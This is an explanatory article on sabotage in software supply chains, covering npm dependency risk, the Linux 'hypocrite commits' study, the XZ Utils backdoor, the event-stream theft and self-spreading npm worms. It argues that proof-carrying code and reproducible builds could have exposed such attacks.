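# Sabotage in software written by others, and proof-carrying code as a remedy

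## What it means to rely on code that others wrote

A software supply chain is all the people, code, tools and servers that a program passes through before it runs. Almost every program has a long one, because programmers take much of an application from libraries, which are separately published pieces of code that each do some job, such as compressing a file, parsing a date or drawing a web page. A library that a program includes and runs is a dependency of that program. Sabotage here means that someone with a legitimate or stolen role in producing a piece of code deliberately puts a harmful behaviour into it. Proof-carrying code is one proposed remedy. The supplier attaches a mathematical proof that the code obeys the receiver's rules, and the receiver's computer checks that proof before it runs the code.

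The code producer supplies the code. It may be a person, a company, an AI agent or a compiler, which is a program that translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can execute. The code consumer receives the code, runs it and suffers any harm it causes. Most programmers both produce and consume code.

### How a program comes together

The npm registry, for example, distributes packages of JavaScript code. A developer lists the packages she wants in a configuration file, each with a version number or a range of acceptable versions, and runs one command. The npm program downloads those packages, then the packages they list, and so on until it has them all. The packages on her own list are her direct dependencies. The rest are transitive dependencies, and she may never have heard of them. *Small World with High Risks* (2019), by Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, reports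 that including Express.js, a framework for web servers, brings in 47 other packages; the core of Spring, a comparable framework for Java, brings in ten.

A library normally has all the permissions of the program that uses it. Operating systems grant permissions to a running program as a whole, not to the separate pieces of code inside it, and a library runs inside the program and shares its memory. If the program can read the customer database and open network connections, so can the date parser it uses, although parsing dates requires neither. Java's SecurityManager could deny sensitive operations to part of a program. Zimmermann and colleagues found no such separation in JavaScript, and at the time Node.js, the system that runs JavaScript on servers, had no sandbox either. Packages could also include scripts that ran during installation with the user's permissions, so a harmful package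 could act before any program called it.

Anyone with an account could publish a package on npm, and the first publisher became its maintainer, a person with the right to change and release it. Nobody systematically vetted new releases, and npm did not require a link between a package and any public copy of its source code.

### One bad author among many

Each contributor's code runs with power over the whole program, so someone who writes only a date parser can empty the database. An attacker therefore needs only one weak point and can choose the easiest, while the defender has to protect every point in every release without knowing where the attack will come.

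A small calculation shows how the exposure grows. Let *p* be the probability that a given maintainer turns saboteur, or loses an account to one, in the course of a year. That maintainer stays sound with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* maintainers stand behind a program and their fates are independent, all of them stay sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

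Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 39 maintainers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each maintainer independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of betraying that trust in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is then 1 − 0.999³⁹, or about 3.8% a year (one in 26), even though each maintainer is very reliable. If each maintainer's chance is 1%, the result is about 32%.

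The formula assumes that maintainers are compromised independently, which is not strictly true, since one phishing campaign can catch several of them in the same week. Correlation cannot raise the probability of at least one compromise by much, because that probability cannot exceed *n* times *p*, here 3.9%, and the independent estimate is already close to this limit. If compromises cluster, bad years become rarer but worse. Using the same *p* for every maintainer is probably a cruder simplification, because attackers look for people who are tired or badly protected. The formula also gives the probability that a maintainer is compromised, not that a given user is harmed, since someone may catch a bad release before that user installs it.

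The figure of 39 maintainers comes from data that end in April 2018, and elsewhere the same study gives rounded figures of 40 maintainers and about 80 packages. Popular packages depended on only about 20 maintainers on average, which lowers the exposure to 2%. But 643 of the 10,000 most popular packages depended on more than a hundred maintainers each, and their exposure exceeds 9.5%. Zimmermann and colleagues treated all of these counts as lower bounds because they include only people who can publish a release, not contributors whose changes a maintainer accepts. The network is even more attractive to an attacker because 391 maintainers could each affect more than 10,000 packages, and 20 well-chosen ones could together reach over half of the registry.

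Newer measurements count packages, not people, so they do not update *n*, but they give no reason to think it has shrunk. According to *Pinning Is Futile* (2025), the median project on the code-hosting site GitHub that uses npm has 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones in the finished product. The transitive count rises to 848 with development tools included, and these matter too because they run on the developer's own machine. The projects are mostly applications, which sit at the top of the dependency tree, so comparing these counts with the 80 packages of 2018 does not measure growth.

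Projects also vary widely around the average. *Opportunities and Security Risks of Technical Leverage* (2024) cites an analysis of 300,000 npm packages in which half had at least 22 transitive dependencies and a quarter had at least 95. The mean number of direct dependencies differs between programming communities. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go* (2025) reports 30.9 for npm projects, 13.7 for Cargo (the registry for Rust), 5.4 for Maven (Java) and 4.2 for PyPI (Python). A project with few direct dependencies can still have a large dependency tree. Maven projects, for example, declare few dependencies directly but accumulate more of them transitively.

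### Why the consumer cannot simply look

Consumers can test or read the code they install, but testing works poorly against a saboteur who expects it, because the harmful act can wait for a rare trigger. If the code misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion different numbers every second for a year would cover about 0.17% of the possibilities. Real triggers can be simpler and still escape notice. In his essay *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala recounts the event-stream incident on npm, in which the harm appeared only in narrow circumstances involving bitcoin.

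A program that examines the code instead cannot detect sabotage correctly in every case. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. It states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Suppose a perfect detector existed for programs that ever send a file to a stranger. For any program *P*, we could build a new program that first runs *P*, with *P*'s outside actions disabled, and then sends a file to a stranger. The new program sends the file if and only if *P* finishes. The detector would therefore reveal whether any program finishes or runs for ever, and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

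The theorem does not make any particular program impossible to analyse, and it permits cautious tools that reject every bad program along with some good ones. Strictly, it applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, but too many to check them all.

The remaining option is to read the code carefully, which takes much of the time a library is meant to save. A developer might use a library to avoid spending a week writing her own. If she has to understand every line well enough to rule out hidden harm, she loses much of that week, and she has to repeat the work for each release. So does everyone else who uses the library. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting a single new release of each of the 400 most popular npm packages would mean reading more than 100,000 changed lines. A central team could vet packages on behalf of all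 users. By their estimate, vetting the 1,500 most depended-upon packages would cut the number of unvetted packages behind an average installation tenfold. Users would still have to rely on the team to notice any sabotage in the code it read.

### The “hypocrite commits” study of Linux review

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried to find out how well experienced reviewers spot deliberate flaws in changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Anyone may email a proposed change, or patch, to the kernel's developers, and a maintainer reviews it before it enters the code. In their paper *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted for 2021, Wu and Lu described "hypocrite commits", small patches that fix a minor fault and in doing so create a serious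 one.

Their method relies on the fact that a vulnerability usually needs several conditions at once. A use-after-free bug, for example, needs one piece of code that frees a block of memory and another that keeps using it. If only one is present, there is no bug yet for tools to find. A patch of a few lines can add the other, perhaps by freeing memory in a rarely used error routine, which looks like routine cleanup. In August 2020 the researchers sent such patches to kernel developers from anonymous email addresses. They planned to reveal the fault as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, and to supply a correct one.

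The paper presented three cases to show that the attack was practical. *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (University of Minnesota, 2021) later reported that one of them had turned out to contain no bug, and that the kernel developers had merged it as a valid repair. The other two cases, and a third patch left out of the paper, did contain planted bugs, but none of these three patches entered the kernel. Maintainers recognised one as a near-copy of a patch that the kernel had accepted in 2019 and then removed because it caused a use-after-free. In the other two, the maintainer overlooked the planted bug and objected to other flaws.

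The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board concluded that review had “worked as intended”, as quoted in TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. That is true of the outcome, but it is generous to two reviews in which the dangerous line went unnoticed and the patch failed for some other reason. Three patches also do not establish that the attack works. The symposium's programme committee (IEEE S&P, 2021) found that the paper's description of the experiment was ambiguous and in places misleading, and that the evidence did not support the paper's main claims.

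A better guide, to my mind at least as far as numbers go, would be the historical data in the same paper.

Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs that honest contributors had submitted by mistake between January 2015 and August 2020. Maintainers blocked 56.6% of the bugs in the baseline group and 19.4% of those involving concurrency, where pieces of code run at the same time and interfere with each other. The true rates are probably lower, because the count leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet. A saboteur can also deliberately place bugs where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

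The ethical objections began in November 2020, when Wu and Lu posted the abstract on Twitter. *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter from a group of security professionals and academics to the symposium's chairs, said that the study appeared to experiment on human subjects, namely the developers. Wu and Lu first defended themselves in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* (2020), arguing that they had studied a process and not individuals, and citing an exemption from their university's ethics board, which they had sought only after the criticism. They conceded that they had wasted maintainers' time. The programme committee later found that the board had received too little detail about the experiment. It objected to the deception, the failure to debrief the participants and the risk of putting bugs into critical software, and suggested that a simulated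 project would have worked as well or better.

In April 2021 the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman called for a halt to contributions from the university after the same research group sent more patches, which the group said belonged to a different project. The researchers then apologised in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), explaining that they had not asked permission because maintainers who knew of the study would have been on the lookout. Two days later Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, so as not to benefit from an improperly conducted study or leave it as a model for others. Advance warning can spoil such a test, but security teams routinely avoid this problem by getting consent from an organisation's leaders without telling the reviewers, and the withdrawal letter recommends approaching community leaders beforehand.

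### Four grounds for accepting code

A consumer who cannot examine everything still has to decide what to run. They can base that decision on the producer's reputation, inspection, a sandbox or proof.

Reputation usually works together with a digital signature. The producer computes the signature from the file and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. This check detects forged files and files swapped by a download server, but it does not show what the code does. The signature is equally valid if the producer is hostile, a thief has the key, or an honest author made a mistake. The person who planted the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 was a maintainer authorized to publish releases.

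Kroah-Hartman described how reputation works in the kernel in an exchange with Wu that the University of Minnesota disclosure reproduces. He wrote that he trusted contributors to be around to fix their mistakes, not to always be correct. This is a sensible way to handle mistakes, but it offers little protection against a contributor who wants the fault to stay.

A patient reviewer with good tools can find a lot of harmful code by reading, testing and automatically scanning software, but a clean result means only that this reviewer found nothing with those tools. The result also applies only to the text that the reviewer read. Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that a corrupted compiler can add a backdoor that appears nowhere in the source code.

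A sandbox restricts what a program can reach while it runs, without examining the program's code. If it blocks a compression library from opening network connections, the library cannot send files to a stranger, whatever its author intended. But a sandbox cannot block access that a library needs to do its legitimate job. A payment library needs both the card number and the network, so keeping one from the other would make it useless. Chlipala lists further limits: a sandbox cannot establish that a result is correct, it seldom stops secrets from leaking through channels such as the timing of a computation, and its monitoring slows the program. When it detects misbehaviour, it can often only halt the program, which may itself cause harm.

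### Proofs and proof checkers

A proof about code begins with a specification, which states precisely, in logic, what the code must or must not do. A safety policy is a specification that a code consumer publishes and that incoming code must be proved to obey. A formal proof is a computer file in which every step follows from earlier ones by a rule from a fixed list. A proof checker is a program that confirms each step.

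Suppose a policy allows a library to write only to 100 memory cells, numbered 0 to 99. The library contains a loop that starts a counter at 0, writes to the cell with that number, adds 1, and stops when the counter reaches 100. The counter starts at 0 and only grows, so it is never negative, and the loop writes only while the counter is below 100. Every write therefore lands between 0 and 99. This reasoning does not depend on the input, so it holds for every input.

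A saboteur could add a branch that writes to cell 5,000 only if the input equals one secret 64-bit number. Tests will almost certainly miss it, but a proof must cover every branch, however rarely it runs. For this branch, the proof would have to show either that 5,000 is less than 100 or that no input reaches the branch. Both statements are false, and a sound logic cannot prove a false statement.

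Checking a proof is mostly routine, even when finding it was very hard. If ten rules could apply at each step and the proof takes fifty steps, a blind search may have to try up to 10⁵⁰ sequences, while a checker only has to confirm fifty steps. Proof-search programs do much better than blind search, but none can make the search easy for every statement. Chlipala adds that a library's author understands it better than its users do, so it makes sense for the author to supply the reasoning. Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee first tried out in 1996, is based on this idea.

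Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this arrangement, because the checker only has to determine whether a given file is a valid proof, not whether arbitrary code is safe. The consumer refuses any code without a valid proof, even if the code is harmless. The arrangement also addresses the economic problem, because the producer does the laborious work of constructing the proof once per release, and each consumer only has to run a quick check.

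The consumer still has to trust the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct and honest for a guarantee to hold. With a signature, this includes the producer, everyone who can reach the signing key, the machines that built the release and everyone whose code went into it. With a proof, it includes the checker, the rules of the logic, the specification, the hardware and the description of that hardware that the proof relies on. The consumer no longer has to trust the producer or the tools that found the proof. A checker can be small enough for a few experts to read in full, unlike the dependencies of a typical web application.

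The specification is the hard part. A proof that a library writes only to its 100 memory cells doesn't show that it puts the right total there. Chlipala distinguishes specifications of isolation, which keep a component from interfering with others, from those that forbid leaks through timing or electrical emissions, and from full functional correctness, which defines exactly what a library must compute. Functional correctness would rule out the wrong total, but it usually takes the library's author the most work, and somebody must first define the right total in logic.

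## The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024

XZ Utils is a free set of programs for compressing files. It includes a library, liblzma, that lets other programs read and write the same format. Lasse Collin and a small group started it in 2005, and by 2021 he was maintaining it alone and unpaid. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which combine thousands of separately written programs into complete operating systems, depend on it heavily. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it. In February 2024 a second maintainer, known only as Jia Tan, released a version containing a secret way into the machines running it.

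### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Jia Tan's first patch, sent on 29 October 2021, added a settings file for text editors. More small patches followed, and according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) they look harmless even in hindsight. Collin had accepted four of them by April 2022.

Strangers then began to complain on the project's mailing list. Someone called Jigar Kumar said that patches waited there for years, and wrote in June that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin replied the next day that he had not lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Two weeks later someone called Dennis Ens said he was sorry about Collin's mental health problems and suggested that Collin hand over part of his work. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer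 already".

*Closing the Chain* (2025) classes Kumar and Ens as suspected sock puppets, false identities invented to simulate independent support. If so, they exploited a real problem, because Collin had too little time, and Jia Tan did help. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) classified every line that Jia Tan changed and found more documentation and translations than source code. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's patches competently, answered users and announced releases. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes without anyone's approval, and in March 2023 Jia Tan built a first release, version 5.4.2.

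Unlike the Minnesota researchers, who had to get their flawed patches past a Linux maintainer, Jia Tan spent over a year becoming a maintainer of XZ Utils. Przymus and Durieux count only eight malicious commits (recorded changes to the code), all from 2024.

### Two releases and a slow login

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added several files to the project's test data. Version 5.6.0 came out the next day, and two days later Debian added it to "unstable", the branch where it tries out new packages.

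On 4 March, Red Hat's systems reported errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects faulty use of memory. Jia Tan published a sham fix on 8 March and the real fix a day later, disguised as a routine regeneration of the test files. The real fix went out in version 5.6.1. To get the new versions adopted, Jia Tan emailed a Fedora developer and filed a request with Ubuntu, while someone using the name Hans Jansen lobbied Debian.

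Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, had meanwhile noticed that remote logins on Debian unstable were using a lot of processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a login attempt certain to be refused took 0.299 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.807 seconds with it. He traced the extra half second to liblzma, warned Debian privately on 28 March and told the public the next day, 34 days after the release of version 5.6.0. Most distributions that had adopted the new versions had put them only in pre-release systems.

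The backdoor caused the delay by searching memory for the function it was meant to replace. If Jia Tan had made that search faster, Freund might have had no reason to investigate.

### From a compression library to the login service

XZ's developers kept their source code in a public Git repository, which records every change and its author. But distributions often compile from a release archive, a compressed file that a maintainer assembles and uploads by hand. The archives for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained an altered build script, part of the instructions for turning source code into a finished library. The altered version was not in the repository. When it ran, it decoded two of the supposed test files into machine code and inserted this payload into liblzma. Compression projects normally include damaged and peculiar files because they need them to test their decoders.

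The backdoor targeted sshd, the OpenSSH program through which administrators log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH itself does not use liblzma, but Debian and several other distributions had modified sshd to notify systemd, the program that starts and stops services, when sshd was ready. The systemd library they added for this loaded liblzma, so the compression code ran inside the login service with access to all its memory.

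A running program keeps a table of the addresses of functions in other libraries. As sshd starts, the system fills in this table and then locks it against changes. In 2023, Hans Jansen had contributed a feature that let liblzma run some of its own code before the lock, officially to choose the fastest version of a checksum function. The payload used that moment to replace the address of a function that sshd calls when it checks a login key. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that anyone with the attacker's private key could then run commands on the server without logging in. Other users noticed only the delay.

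### Why each defence let the release through

The altered build script was not in the repository, so reviewers there could not see it. They could see the test files, but only as meaningless binary data. A note in the test directory, written long before Jia Tan arrived, explained that many of the files had no better source code than the files themselves. Ordinary review also missed a small typo in a change made on 28 February. The typo disabled XZ's use of Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up permissions it does not need. Collin is recorded as the committer, and he may simply have overlooked the typo.

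The signatures were valid because the saboteur was an authorised signer. In *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin, under the user name Larhzu, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both archives. Because the attacker owned the key, there was no other owner to notice and protest, as there is when a thief publishes from a stolen account.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source programs by feeding them unusual inputs and watching for crashes. Jia Tan became a contact for XZ at OSS-Fuzz, and in July 2023 asked Google to leave Jansen's feature out of the test builds. An automated check confirmed that Jia Tan was a maintainer, and Google merged the request quickly. The exclusion may have made little difference, because the script inserted the payload only when it detected that a Debian or RPM package was being built (RPM is the format that Fedora and Red Hat use). A developer who compiled the same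 archive for a quick test would have got a library without the payload.

Valgrind, on the other hand, did raise an alarm. The person responsible for explaining it was Jia Tan.

The distributions' packagers were the last people who could have stopped the release. One of them wrote on Debian's mailing list (2024) that Debian had no automatic check that an archive matched the repository. XZ was not unusual in relying on handmade archives. Lins and colleagues found that only 10 of 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on used the archive that the hosting site generates directly from the repository. They could not establish where the code for nine of the packages came from.

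A crude comparison would also have raised many false alarms, because maintainers routinely add manuals and generated build files to an archive. Another message to Debian's list (2024) proposed that Debian delete the generated files and regenerate them. This would have either removed the altered script or exposed it as a difference.

Vincent Bernat doubted that building from Git would have prevented the attack. In the Debian thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), he argued that the saboteur would then have put the script in Git as well. I think he is half right. A patient attacker adapts, and nobody objected to the test files or the Landlock typo, which were both in the repository. But Jia Tan had write access to that repository for more than a year and still kept the script out of it, presumably because developers read and question changes there.

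### What a proof would have had to cover

A safety policy for liblzma could have been quite modest. Let *A* be the memory that the library may change: its own variables, its working space and the output areas that the calling program gives it. Let *W* be the set of all addresses to which it writes, on any input, from the moment the system loads it. The policy is then

*W* ⊆ *A*.

The table of function addresses lies outside *A*, and the payload had to change an entry in that table. The infected library therefore violates the policy, so no proof of compliance exists in a sound logic. The attacker's secret key makes no difference, because the forbidden write happens before anyone connects.

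The policy would have to apply "from the moment the system loads" the library, because one that covered only the compression and decompression functions would have missed the attack, which made its change before sshd called either of them. The policy would also have to stop the library from getting the operating system to make the change for it. It would have to require liblzma to choose one of its own functions when it selects between versions of a function at start-up.

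The backdoor entered during the build, so a proof about the source code in the repository would have been true but would not have exposed it. Debian would have had to check a proof about the finished machine code, and run the checker somewhere the build script could not reach. Otherwise, a hostile script could have replaced the checker or rewritten the policy.

There is a property of the build itself that would have excluded this particular trick, namely that test data must not influence the library. Write build(*s*, *t*) for the library that results from source code *s* and test files *t*. The requirement is that

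build(*s*, *t*) = build(*s*, *t*′)

for every alternative set of test files *t*′. Proving this about an arbitrary build script would be hard. Enforcing it is easier, because a sandbox can withhold the test files until the library is finished. The saboteur would then have had to hide the payload somewhere else, perhaps in the script itself, where its bulk would be harder to explain.

Neither property makes liblzma trustworthy in general. Distributions use XZ to unpack the source code of other programs, so a library that wrote only where it should could still plant a backdoor in another program by altering one line of a file as it unpacked it. Ruling that out requires functional correctness, which means that for every valid compressed file, the output is exactly what the format defines. Code with the Landlock typo would have satisfied all of these properties, because the typo only switched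 off a protection.

Lins and colleagues discuss running such a library in a separate process, which would also have kept it away from sshd's memory. Browsers already isolate risky components this way. Doing so slows the program somewhat and, more importantly, requires a lot of custom work for each program. Systemd's developers had already accepted an even simpler remedy on 5 March 2024, a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma automatically. This would apparently have defeated the attack once distributions adopted it.

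### What has changed since

Collin reviewed almost three years of commits and published clean releases in May 2024. Przymus and Durieux report that a long-standing contributor has become the second maintainer and that the project is more active than before Jia Tan arrived. They also report that OpenSSH's developers looked for ways to make the distributions' modifications unnecessary, and that developers of Autoconf, a tool that generates build scripts, began adding syntax checks that might catch a typo like the Landlock one.

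Funding has changed less. Collin opened a donation account in January 2025, although Finnish law prevents him from accepting donations from people in Finland. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) credits the affair with renewing debate about funding volunteer projects. Lins and colleagues had argued that paid maintainers have more time for review and cost more to bribe.

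More technical work has gone into release archives. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues that people should spend their auditing time on the source code in the repository, not on the many generated files in archives. The PostgreSQL database project already lets anyone regenerate its release archive from the repository and confirm that it is identical to the published one. This works well, but each project has to adopt it separately.

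*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) proposes a check that a distribution can run without the maintainer's help. NixOS, the distribution Malka works on, had also shipped the malicious version. It needs XZ before it has the tools to build XZ from the repository, so it must first build from the maintainer's archive. Malka would build XZ again from the repository once those tools exist, then compare the two libraries bit by bit. Any difference would be grounds for suspicion. The check requires reproducible builds, in which the same source always yields the same file, and it requires the sabotage to be active during the comparison. Jia Tan's script looked for signs of a Debian or RPM build, so an ordinary NixOS build may well have produced two matching, clean libraries. The comparison would be more convincing if Debian ran it on its own packages.

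Debian had not closed the gap by October 2025. That month, a Debian developer's audit, *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, found that 93% of Debian's source packages were on its Git server. The exceptions included Bash and Coreutils, which supply many of the basic commands on a Linux system. The audit also found that no rule required packages to be on the server and nothing forced an uploaded package to match its repository.

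*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* goes further and proposes requiring several parties to review and certify a module, so that no single maintainer could release it alone. This would address the failure at XZ more directly than comparing archives, but it needs reviewers, and for years hardly anyone but Collin worked on XZ.

### Who was responsible

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and FOSS Force still described the culprit as unknown in July 2026. The name may stand for one person or a team. Freund considered whether an intruder had taken over an honest developer's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

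Przymus and Durieux found no direct links between the other accounts, and they leave open whether Hans Jansen's change was part of the plan or an honest improvement that Jia Tan later exploited. Jansen reappeared to promote the infected release, which makes the innocent explanation hard to believe.

Many commentators suspect that a government was behind the backdoor. Researchers at the internet company Akamai observed in *Alles, was Sie über die XZ Utils Backdoor wissen müssen* that state-backed groups usually run operations of this length, but they could not attribute this one. Lins and colleagues likewise speculated about a sophisticated organisation with stable funding. Both inferences rest on the patience and skill of the work, which narrow the range of suspects but do not identify a country.

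The time stamps on Jia Tan's commits do not settle it either, because anyone can set a computer's clock to another time zone. A few seemed to show a second time zone, but Colomar (2024) called this misleading after finding, for example, that Collin had written one of the commits in question. He concluded that Jia Tan's own activity was consistently eight hours ahead of Greenwich, the time in China, Singapore and Western Australia.

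The attacker's purpose is also unknown. No use of the backdoor has been confirmed, and *XZ Utils Backdoor* notes that nobody has seen the code the attacker meant to run through it.

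## Malicious packages in the npm registry, 2018 to 2026

Jia Tan's backdoor had to pass through the distributions, whose packagers had a chance to examine it. The npm registry has no such stage, so a new release of a JavaScript package is available to everyone as soon as its maintainer uploads it. GitHub, which owns npm, says that publishers upload more than 30,000 packages a day and that it scans every version.

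### How an update reaches its users

An npm version number has three parts, as in 3.3.5. By convention, authors raise the first part when a change may break programs that use the package. The caret range ^3.3.5 accepts any version from 3.3.5 up to but not including 4.0.0. The caret is stricter for versions that start with zero, so ^0.1.0 accepts only versions that begin with 0.1. On a fresh installation, npm normally takes the newest version in the range, and does the same for every transitive dependency. A lock file can record the exact versions so that later installations repeat them until someone updates the file.

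Developers can switch off the scripts that packages run during installation, such as preinstall hooks. Until recently, a dependency fetched from a Git repository could still run code even with scripts switched off, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). GitHub added an option to block these dependencies but left it off by default to avoid breaking existing projects.

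Maintainers have traditionally published with a token, a secret string that npm accepts instead of a password. One token often covers every package its owner may release. Anyone who holds it can publish a version within the ranges that thousands of programs accept, and the next fresh installation of each program will fetch that version.

### event-stream and the bitcoin wallet

Dominic Tarr had written more than 450 npm packages, including event-stream, which helps programs process data piece by piece. In August or early September 2018 a stranger with the user name right9ctrl offered to take over event-stream, and Tarr, who had not used it for years, agreed. "I don't get anything from maintaining this module," he wrote afterwards, as quoted in eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*. The package had about two million downloads a week, according to *A Systematic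 Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (2022).

After a few harmless changes, right9ctrl added the dependency flatmap-stream on 9 September, with the version range ^0.1.0, and released event-stream 3.3.6. The malicious code arrived on 5 October in flatmap-stream 0.1.1, which that range accepted. Programs that depended on event-stream ^3.3.5 could then receive it without any further change to event-stream. right9ctrl also removed the dependency and released event-stream 4.0.0. Anyone who read the newest code would have found nothing wrong, but existing users stayed on 3.3.6 because the range ^3.3.5 excludes 4.0.0.

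The target was Copay, a bitcoin wallet that depended on event-stream. The first stage of the malicious code tried to decrypt two long strings in a test file, using the description of the program being built as the key. Only Copay's description worked, and in any other program the code stopped without an error message. In Copay, the second stage checked whether the developers were building a release version, and if so inserted the third stage into a file of an unrelated barcode library. That stage ran in the finished wallet on users' devices. It marked accounts with more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash and sent their private keys to a server in Malaysia.

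As with XZ, a side effect led to the discovery. The first stage called an outdated encryption function, and on 29 October a developer reported the resulting warning to another project. Three weeks later a user recognised that this was probably an attack, and npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious release. *Practical Automated Detection of Malicious npm Packages* (2022) puts the number of installations before removal at several million. The code would have done nothing in almost all of these installations.

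The Greek and American study assessed tools that might have caught the attack. Static analysis examines code without running it, but most of the harmful code was encrypted and the key was in another program's description. Such tools also tend to examine a library's public repository, where the malicious file did not appear. Dynamic analysis monitors code as it runs, and would have detected the theft only in a release build of Copay connected to the live bitcoin network. Pinning dependencies to exact versions might have delayed the attack until Copay's developers next updated them.

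The study described a sandbox around each library as more promising, because flatmap-stream only had to transform data and never needed the file system. It also suggested that a tool could have observed the library's outputs on many inputs and generated a clean replacement from them. That approach seems unlikely to work for much larger libraries.

### Worms that publish themselves

In another attack in 2018, thieves used the stolen credentials of a maintainer of the package eslint-scope to publish a version that uploaded the credentials of the people who installed it. Some of those people were presumably maintainers too, so the thieves could have tampered with their packages as well.

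In September 2025 someone automated that step with a worm known as Shai-Hulud, which spread to hundreds of npm packages (The Hacker News, 2025). *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains how a later variant spread. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches the machine for secrets. If it finds an npm token, it looks up which packages the token's owner maintains, downloads them, adds itself and a preinstall hook to each, raises the version numbers and publishes the results in the owner's name.

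A simple model shows what decides whether such a worm dies out. Let *r* be the average number of further publishing accounts that each captured account yields. If *r* is below 1, a single stolen account leads to an expected total of

1/(1 − *r*)

captured accounts, which is 2 for *r* = 0.5 and 10 for *r* = 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the worm can keep growing until people remove the infected versions or it runs out of victims. Quick removal lowers *r*, and infecting a popular package raises it.

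The SANDWORM_MODE campaign of February 2026 consisted of at least 19 packages under two publisher names. The security company Socket found them, and Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* describes how they worked. Their names, such as suport-color, resembled those of popular packages and AI coding tools, and they did what their victims expected. They also stole some credentials within seconds, then waited 48 to 96 hours before searching more thoroughly and spreading. They skipped the wait on the automated machines that build and test software, presumably because many of those machines exist for only a few minutes. To spread, they used the stolen credentials to add a malicious dependency to the victim's own projects or publish infected packages from the victim's account. npm deleted the packages after Socket's warning.

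Later campaigns started from established packages and were much larger. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development libraries, in six minutes. In another attack that month, an attacker used one compromised account to release 639 malicious versions of 323 packages. Researchers found that 637 of these releases came within 22 minutes, about one every two seconds.

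The ChainDrop worm hit still more packages on 4 August, after attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a library for storing data. OpenNET's *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* counts 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reports over 1,300 versions and two billion monthly downloads. The download figure is a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated systems fetch the same package repeatedly and most of those downloads were of earlier, clean versions.

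Detection has become faster. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), on 8 October researchers caught an infected release from Tensorlake, a company that runs AI-generated code in isolation, about 11 minutes after publication. The package usually has 12,000 downloads a week, or about 13 in 11 minutes. For keyv, with around 127 million a week, the figure would be nearly 140,000. Not all of those downloads would fetch the new version, but a worm can spread even if only a few of them are by package maintainers.

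The attacks have continued. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* reports that in late October researchers traced a worm called testmetest to 25 package names and 42 legitimate GitHub repositories. In November an attacker used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to probe more than 61,000 repositories. At least 50 of those accounts appear to belong to people who publish packages, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), although the attacker seemed more interested in cloud service credentials.

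Switching off installation scripts would have stopped many of these infections, but attackers can get around this. The package indexed-btree, which npm removed in September 2026, kept its malicious loader in code that runs when a program uses the package (The Hacker News, *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal*, 2026).

### Trusted publishing and provenance attestations

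GitHub responded to Shai-Hulud mainly by making it harder to publish with stolen credentials. Maintainers who publish from their own computers now need two-factor authentication, and npm has replaced its old tokens with ones that expire. New publishing tokens last at most 90 days, according to the OpenJS Foundation. Expiry helps protect against theft of old tokens left on forgotten machines, but it does little against a worm that uses a token within minutes of stealing it.

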